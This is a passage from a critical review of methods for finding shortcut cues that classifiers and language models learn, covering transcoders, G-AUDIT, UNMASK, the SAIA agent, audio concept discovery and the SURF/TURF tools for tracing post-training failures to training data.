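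The direction by itself shows what fine-tuning changed in the weights. Blocking it reduced the unwanted answers, which is evidence that the behaviour depended on that change. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and tested the models with questions chosen to reveal it. Every update has a strongest direction, whether or not the data contain a shortcut. In a simple task, that direction could be the intended cue, and blocking it would remove what the developer wanted the model to learn. The researchers therefore recommend inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the subject to judge whether it is spurious.

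### Strong links between concepts that rarely occur together

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts in trained vision transformers. They first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce part of the transformer's internal computation using 6,144 units per layer, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something recognisable, such as wheels, a grid or a school bus, and the researchers call them concepts. A person identifies what a concept represents by looking at the images that activate it most.

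The transcoder's weights also show how concepts connect. The link from concept $s$ to a later concept $t$ is strong if the pattern that $s$ adds to the computation closely matches the pattern that activates $t$. The researchers can calculate the link's strength from the weights alone, without running any images through the network.

To search for shortcuts, they pick a concept that strongly affects the score for a category. For every concept that feeds into it, they compare the strength of the link with how often both concepts are active in images of the category. The images come from three collections to reduce the bias of any one. If the link is strong but the concepts are rarely active together, they flag the earlier concept as spurious. If both numbers are high, they call it causal.

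In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method flagged graffiti as a shortcut for the category "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Earlier researchers had found both with the help of human inspection. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only two shortcuts, both already known.

A strong link can also be accidental. Chen and colleagues explain that thousands of concepts share the network's internal space, so unrelated ones can appear connected. To correct for this, they multiply each link by the share of images in which both concepts are active. A link of strength 10 between concepts that are active together in 1% of images then counts as 0.1, while a link of strength 1 between concepts active together in half of them counts as 0.5. The correction helped identify concepts that matter. When the researchers neutralised the ten concepts with the strongest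 corrected links for each of 50 categories, CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, compared with 48% when they chose the ten by uncorrected links. But the correction can't distinguish a real link to a rare cue from an accidental link, because it weakens both equally.

The method can also mistake a shortcut for a cause when the data are ambiguous. If every available photograph of a freight car showed graffiti, the two concepts would nearly always be active together, and the method would classify graffiti as causal. It can recognise graffiti as a shortcut only if the images used for counting include enough freight cars without graffiti. The researchers acknowledge that their graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

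A separate experiment removed a shortcut the researchers already knew about. They trained a linear probe on CLIP's activations to classify the Waterbirds photographs, then found which concepts it used on images with water backgrounds and which it used on images with land backgrounds. They assumed that the concepts used on both described birds and the rest described backgrounds, and neutralised the rest. Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds in front of land fell from 98% to 95%. Neutralising the same number of randomly chosen active concepts instead reduced accuracy on waterbirds in front of land to 22%.

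This is good evidence that the probe's answers depended on the removed concepts. It is weaker evidence that the probe now relied on the bird, because a general shift towards answering "waterbird" would also raise the first figure and lower the second. Accuracy on landbirds in front of water would help rule out such a shift, but the comparison covers only the two groups with land backgrounds. The comparison also doesn't test discovery, since somebody had to sort the training images by background first. For the automatic search, the link weights show only that the network encodes a connection. An intervention, such as neutralising the concept or adding graffiti to a photograph, is needed to show that the network relies on it.

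### Ranking recorded attributes

It is also possible to search the dataset before training the classifier. Nathan Drenkow and colleagues do this in G-AUDIT, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, which ranks recorded attributes by how useful they are for predicting the label and how well a network can detect them. An earlier paper by the same group, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, defines both quantities for medical images. For an attribute $A$, such as the hospital or the presence of a ruler, and a diagnosis $Y$, they are

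$$\text{utility} = I(A; Y), \qquad \text{detectability} = I(\hat{A}; A \mid Y).$$

Utility is the information that the attribute gives about the diagnosis, so it measures predictivity. To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image. They then calculate how much information the network's prediction $\hat{A}$ gives about the true attribute among images with the same diagnosis.

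Holding the diagnosis fixed prevents an attribute from seeming detectable only because it is correlated with the diagnosis. Suppose that 90% of malignant skin lesions and 10% of benign ones have an attribute that has no effect on the image. A network that recognises malignancy could still predict the attribute with 90% accuracy by answering "yes" for every malignant lesion and "no" for every benign one. Among malignant lesions alone, its answer never changes, so the attribute's detectability is correctly measured as zero. Pavlak and colleagues confirmed this by inventing an attribute and assigning it to photographs without altering them. When the attribute was correlated with malignancy, networks predicted it much better than chance, but its detectability was indistinguishable from zero.

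They also planted real artefacts, including noise and JPEG compression, in the 7,387 skin photographs left in the HAM10000 collection after they removed repeated images of the same lesion. They trained classifiers to recognise malignant lesions and tested them on images where the artefact pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The method detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and correlation. The other four involved very mild compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers. Performance fell further when an artefact had greater utility, and among artefacts of equal utility it fell further for the more detectable ones (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80).

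The photographs came from two sites, and among the attributes already recorded for them, the source ranked first, ahead of skin type, rulers and ink markings. It was both more useful and more detectable than the others. The researchers left out age, sex and the lesion's position on the body because doctors have good reasons to consider them. They had to make that choice themselves because the ranking doesn't measure whether a cue is legitimate.

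A high rank means that a cue is present in the data and a network can extract it. It does not show that a particular classifier encodes or relies on the cue, so the researchers treat the ranking as a guide to what to test next. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), a set of tools for medical images, instead checks what a trained network's activations encode. It combines several detectors because single detectors raise false alarms. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of 12 detectors reported one, but a shortcut was never reported by seven or more together. The toolkit needs labels for the attributes it checks.

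The detectability measure also fails when the training data are fully ambiguous. If every malignant lesion has a ruler beside it and no benign lesion does, the diagnosis determines whether there is a ruler, which leaves nothing to predict among images with the same diagnosis. Detectability is then zero even though the ruler is plainly visible. The method therefore needs some counterexamples. It also needs the attribute to be recorded, so if a dataset has a column for rulers but none for camera settings, the method can't rank camera settings.

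## Having language models propose cues and test them

Language models can suggest cues that a dataset doesn't record. The language model reads some of the training examples and lists properties that might be shortcuts, and a second step tests whether a classifier relies on them. This saves people from listing the cues themselves, but it limits the search to cues that the language model can identify and put into words.

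### Cues written as short programs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies this approach to text classifiers. Its main dataset is MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, each a premise followed by a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" otherwise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and used negation words unusually often when they had to write a contradiction.

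The researchers gave GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, in batches of 40. For each batch, they asked for at most five surface patterns that recur in the examples but are not needed for the task. For each pattern, GPT-4o also had to write a line of Python that returns true or false for any sentence pair. The line for negation returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "never", "no" and "mustn't". A program can then count each cue in the data, check whether an edit has removed it, and sort examples for retraining.

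GPT-4o returned 625 candidates, exactly five for each of the 125 batches, so the limit in the prompt probably determined the number. The researchers merged near-duplicates and had a second model, Qwen3-32B, check that each line of code matched its description. This left 172 candidates.

Only then did they look at the labels. They split the pairs into two parts and kept a candidate if it was significantly associated with a label in both, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the cue in examples with the label to the odds of finding it in the others. In 300 pairs with 100 of each label, about 32 contradictions and 28 other pairs would contain one of the negation words, which gives

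$$\frac{32/68}{28/172} \approx 2.9.$$

The exact figure is 2.86. The paper's introduction gives it for the word "never" alone, but its tables give it for the whole list of 21 words. The researchers ranked the remaining candidates by odds ratio, how many examples with the label contain the cue, and how often the cue is right, then kept the top ten.

The screening has an optional rule that drops any cue found in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, on the grounds that such a cue is probably part of the label's definition. Using this rule on fully ambiguous data would be a mistake. In the training set of Spanish code and English prose, every passage labeled X is in Spanish, so the rule would discard language as a possible cue.

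### From correlation to reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. To check whether these classifiers use negation as a cue for contradiction, the researchers took pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The cue passes the test if a classifier predicts "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without negation words.

This test uses combinations where the cue and the label disagree, but only those that the training data already contain. In the example above, 28 of the 60 pairs with a negation word are of this kind. Such pairs would be rare with a stronger shortcut, and a fully ambiguous training set would have none. All ten cues passed for both classifiers. The test can't show by itself that a classifier relies on a cue, because sentences with negation, for example, may be harder for some other reason.

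The last step therefore removes the cue. GPT-4o edits a contradiction so that the hypothesis no longer contains a listed word but still contradicts the premise. The line of Python confirms that the words are gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the relationship without seeing the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. The researchers then compute

$$\Delta p = p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{original pair}).$$

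A cue counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. For negation, BERT's probability fell by 7.9 points on edits of 421 pairs. Both classifiers met both criteria in all three training runs.

Nine of the ten cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. These are five of them:

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall for BERT | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
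|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | No | No |

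A classifier can ignore a cue that is strongly correlated with a label, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as evidence of this, is a poor example. The fall was almost as large as for negation but, with only 27 edited pairs, was not statistically significant. They estimate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting the effect. Every hypothesis that fits this rule also contains one of the 21 negation words, which BERT does use. The most likely explanation is that there were too few edits to detect the effect.

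### What else an edit changes

In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis denied that Hindu or Buddhist temples in Nepal can have the pagoda form, saying that "no one knows" how to build it. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The hypothesis is still negated, but the edit passed because "cannot" is not on the list of 21 words. GPT-4o's instructions had ruled out such synonyms. If BERT also responds to "cannot", the edit understates how much BERT relies on negation.

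The edit also deliberately removed the word "all" twice from the premise, because the pair contained four of the ten cues and GPT-4o tries to remove them together. Any fall in probability then counts towards all four cues. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper limits on what each cue contributes.

Changes of meaning are a more serious problem. A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that 45 had kept their label. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier that ignores negation words and is always fully confident would show a 10-point fall in its average probability of "contradiction", and the method would report that it relies on negation. The real effect is probably smaller, since the five failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". For three of the cues, RoBERTa's probabilities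 barely moved on the same edits that were given to BERT, so changes of meaning can't have had a large effect there. For negation, where both classifiers' probabilities moved, changes of meaning could account for a good part of the 7.9 points.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied unintended changes in a similar setting. To measure how much properties such as sentiment affect reward models' scores, they had GPT-4o rewrite positive answers as negative ones and the reverse. When a second rewrite restored the original sentiment, the rewards did not return to their original values. GPT-4o had also changed other things. For example, it nearly always corrected typos.

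Their solution is to compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. Both have been through GPT-4o, so neither has typos, and the benefit of correcting them cancels out. This works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward separately from the sentiment. UNMASK compares each edit with the original, so its results include any such side effects. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study language models that act as judges, points out that even a rewrite that passes its checks can change the content being judged. Its mathematical analysis allows for some such errors if they are small compared with the intended change.

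### Retraining with the discovered cues

Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues to retrain the classifiers, which they then tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words often wrongly suggest entailment. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4%, barely better than guessing, to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about one point. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%.

The improvement shows that the cues were useful, but it's weak evidence that GPT-4o discovered them. Researchers have written about word overlap in MNLI for years, and GPT-4o may have been trained on their papers. The prompt also includes word overlap and length ratios as examples of things a line of code could measure. Four of the ten selected cues are of these two kinds, so the claim that the method rediscovers word overlap "independently" is too strong.

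The results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not, are more convincing. The dataset also has labels for eight groups of people that a comment may mention, which the researchers withheld. Six of the ten selected cues contained names for these groups, and together they covered every group except men and women. Retraining BERT's last layer with the cues raised accuracy on the worst combination of group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups labeled by hand. When the candidate cues came from simple word statistics instead of GPT-4o, accuracy was 68.2%. With a different retraining method, though, word statistics alone did better than UNMASK (69.3% against 66.0%).

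Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", another of the ten cues, had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them is hardly a shortcut. The method measures whether a classifier uses a cue, but people have to decide whether it should.

On film reviews, the screening selected words such as "superb" and "worst", but by the editing test, BERT used none of them. The researchers could test five cues on one collection of reviews and eight on another, and the average falls were 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected this because the words express what the task measures, but that would be a reason for a classifier to use them. A better explanation is that each edited review had to remain positive or negative, so it still contained other praise or criticism. Reviews in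 the second collection average 231 words, which leaves plenty of room for it. BERT can therefore follow words like "superb" without needing any one of them, so the edits have the same limit as the experiments of Burgert and colleagues.

### An agent that experiments on image classifiers

UNMASK collects all its candidate cues before testing any. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called SAIA that uses the result of each test to choose the next. SAIA is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can write and run code. Given an image classifier and the name of an object, such as a teddy bear, it looks at the photographs the classifier scores highest, proposes features they share, and tests those features by generating new images or editing existing ones.

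Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model describes 20 new images of the object, ten that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator produces the images, and if the classifier's average scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. In one run, it first concluded that the classifier preferred teddy bears in educational settings. It then found that images of a child playing with the bear scored highest, and revised its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

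To evaluate SAIA, the researchers built 130 artificial classifiers with 18 types of bias. Each combines an object detector with a second model that detects an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the attribute is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores of new images more accurately over successive rounds. They also did better than those of a similar agent that didn't check its conclusions, even when the researchers ran that agent ten times and took the best answer.

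The researchers also gave GPT-4 the true description of each bias and asked whether SAIA or a competing method had come closer. It chose SAIA about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would be a tie. The comparison doesn't show how often SAIA was right.

Ten further classifiers had two biases each. Five gave high scores only when both attributes were present, for example to wooden benches on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. The other five gave high scores when either attribute was present. SAIA identified both attributes in one of these, one attribute in another, and neither in the remaining three. These classifiers are harder to diagnose because removing one attribute may leave the score unchanged. They are also more relevant here, since a classifier trained on ambiguous labels may have learned to use either cue.

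SAIA also examined two widely used models, YOLOv8 and CLIP. It concluded that YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs, the average score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. Photographs with crosswalks may also show pedestrians more clearly, so the crosswalk might not explain the whole difference. SAIA also reported that CLIP scores teachers higher in classrooms. The difference was clear on generated images (0.22 against 0.17) but small on real ones (0.25 against 0.23).

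### Naming what an audio classifier hears

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, first find which parts of a recording affect the classifier, and only then ask language models to name what those parts contain.

One method silences or adds noise to different tenth-of-a-second segments of a recording and records how the classifier's output changes. It then keeps the most important 10% of the recording and silences the rest. Six models that accept audio describe what remains, and a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts that distinguish the class from the others. A concept counts only if it comes from at least three of the six models.

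The researchers planted five shortcuts by choosing recordings in which two sounds naturally occur together. For example, every recording of applause in one training set also contained laughter. They trained a second classifier on applause without laughter for comparison. To check whether the first classifier had learned each shortcut, they tested it with and without the accompanying sound. The score is the average of two accuracies, one on the target sound and one on all other sounds, so guessing gives 0.5.

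| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Accompanying sound among the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Yes, "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Yes, "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Yes, "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | No, only "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | No |

The classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method identified three of them. It correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier, and it reported none of the accompanying sounds for the classifiers trained without them. A person listening to the recordings might well have recognised the "Continuous Sound" as wind.

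The method therefore raised no false alarms about the planted sounds, but it reported other odd concepts. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, it returned "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion" alongside "Applause", and more audio models agreed on "Beep" than on "Applause". Bolaños and colleagues explain "Explosion" as misidentified applause and "Beep" as music cut off abruptly. Half of the applause recordings had music labels, so the classifier could have been using music, but the researchers did not test this. Their scoring counts the result for a clean classifier as a success if the returned concepts include the target sound, regardless of what else they include.

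### Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data

Post-training turns a pretrained large language model into an assistant. Developers assemble the data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to connect these behaviours with accidental features of the datasets. For example, when someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it said no and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

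Their search tool, SURF, starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also has a large collection of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from an open post-training dataset. In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes at a time and has a language model write a prompt that fits them all. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

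$$w(a) = \sum_{j:\,a \in A_j} s_j,$$

where $A_j$ is the set of attributes used for prompt $j$ and $s_j$ is its score. An attribute that appears in two of the kept prompts, with scores of 90 and 70, gets a weight of 160, so the next round draws it twice as often as one with a weight of 80. Each round usually tries 360 prompts, and a search typically settles within 5 to 15 rounds.

Of the 75 results the researchers kept per search, 52% were real cases of unwarranted contradiction for Haiku 4.5 and 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. These percentages do not show how often users would see such failures, because they come from a deliberate search for failures. The failures did not depend on exact wording. When the researchers paraphrased the best prompts and repeated them, most sets still produced the failure in tens of percent of answers.

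A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the cause. Murray and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. SURF had found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate words. TURF retrieved the 1,000 training answers most similar in this respect to a faulty answer and counted the attributes their prompts shared. Formal, elaborate vocabulary came up 831 times, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such vocabulary is in the other prompts. A count of one word is more informative. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

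Murray and colleagues tested another such link by retraining Tülu 3. About 250 of its training prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the answers reject the claim. These examples are ambiguous because the wording of the question and the false claim both predict the rejection. The model learned to reject true claims in the same wording, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples, or adding questions about real inventors, reduced the error. With these counterexamples added, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

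The same approach can suggest biases in reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had a language model propose reasons for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then tested those reasons by altering the answers. Six candidate biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

### Scoring a discovery method

When researchers plant shortcuts, they can measure recall, the share of real shortcuts that a method finds. The audio method found three of four. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 19% to 99%. Recall also covers only the kinds of cue that the researchers planted. SAIA's benchmark specifies most of its biases as phrases, such as "a red bus", for a model that matches images with text. A good result there shows that SAIA can find cues that fit in a short phrase.

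Precision, the share of reported cues that are real, is harder to measure because a cue that nobody planted could be either a false alarm or an accidental shortcut in the data. "Crowd Noise" may be such a shortcut, since 21 of the 30 applause recordings had crowd-related labels.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) avoids this problem for data in tables. Its benchmark generates the data from a hidden causal model with 351 planted effects across 15 tasks. When an agent proposes an effect, the evaluator changes the relevant variables in the causal model and checks whether the outcome changes as predicted. A correct proposal therefore counts towards precision even if nobody planted it. The best agent had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51. In many of its failures, it found a relevant variable but got the form or conditions of the effect wrong. A list of suspicious words or objects would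 not reveal these errors. Applying the same scoring to a trained classifier would require a reliable way to change any proposed cue without changing anything else, which current edits don't provide.

### Cues a language model is unlikely to propose

The format of the answer rules out some cues. UNMASK can express a cue only as a short piece of code. Of the 37 text cues ranked earlier, code could detect capital letters or the word "walnut", but not flattery or false claims. Ravuru and Srivastava also list topic and style among the things their method can't detect. When they searched for cues in a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed the screening. They note that there may have been no shortcut, or none that a line of code could express. For images, a description can't capture cues that people can't see, such as traces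 left by the camera.

The associations a language model has learned also affect how well it identifies cues. SAIA's descriptions predicted its artificial classifiers less well when their biases ran against stereotypes, as with an apron detector that preferred aprons worn by men. Its image generator also made some biases harder to notice. When asked for a person wearing a tie, it almost always drew a man, which could hide a tie detector's preference for men. When the researchers made the generator draw more men, SAIA still found this bias but needed more rounds.

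A language model's prior knowledge can also help it propose cues. The UNMASK cue that pairs words like "always" with words like "never" occurs in only about 0.4% of sentence pairs. The chance that any of the 125 batches contained it three times is roughly 7%, so GPT-4o probably proposed it after seeing one or two examples, or because it already knew that such datasets contain this pattern. It would not have that knowledge to help it find a rare cue in an unfamiliar dataset.

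Using a different language model may not uncover many new cues. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, its candidates included nine of the ten cues they had selected from GPT-4o's. This overlap makes the search easier to reproduce, but it also suggests that the two models would miss many of the same cues.
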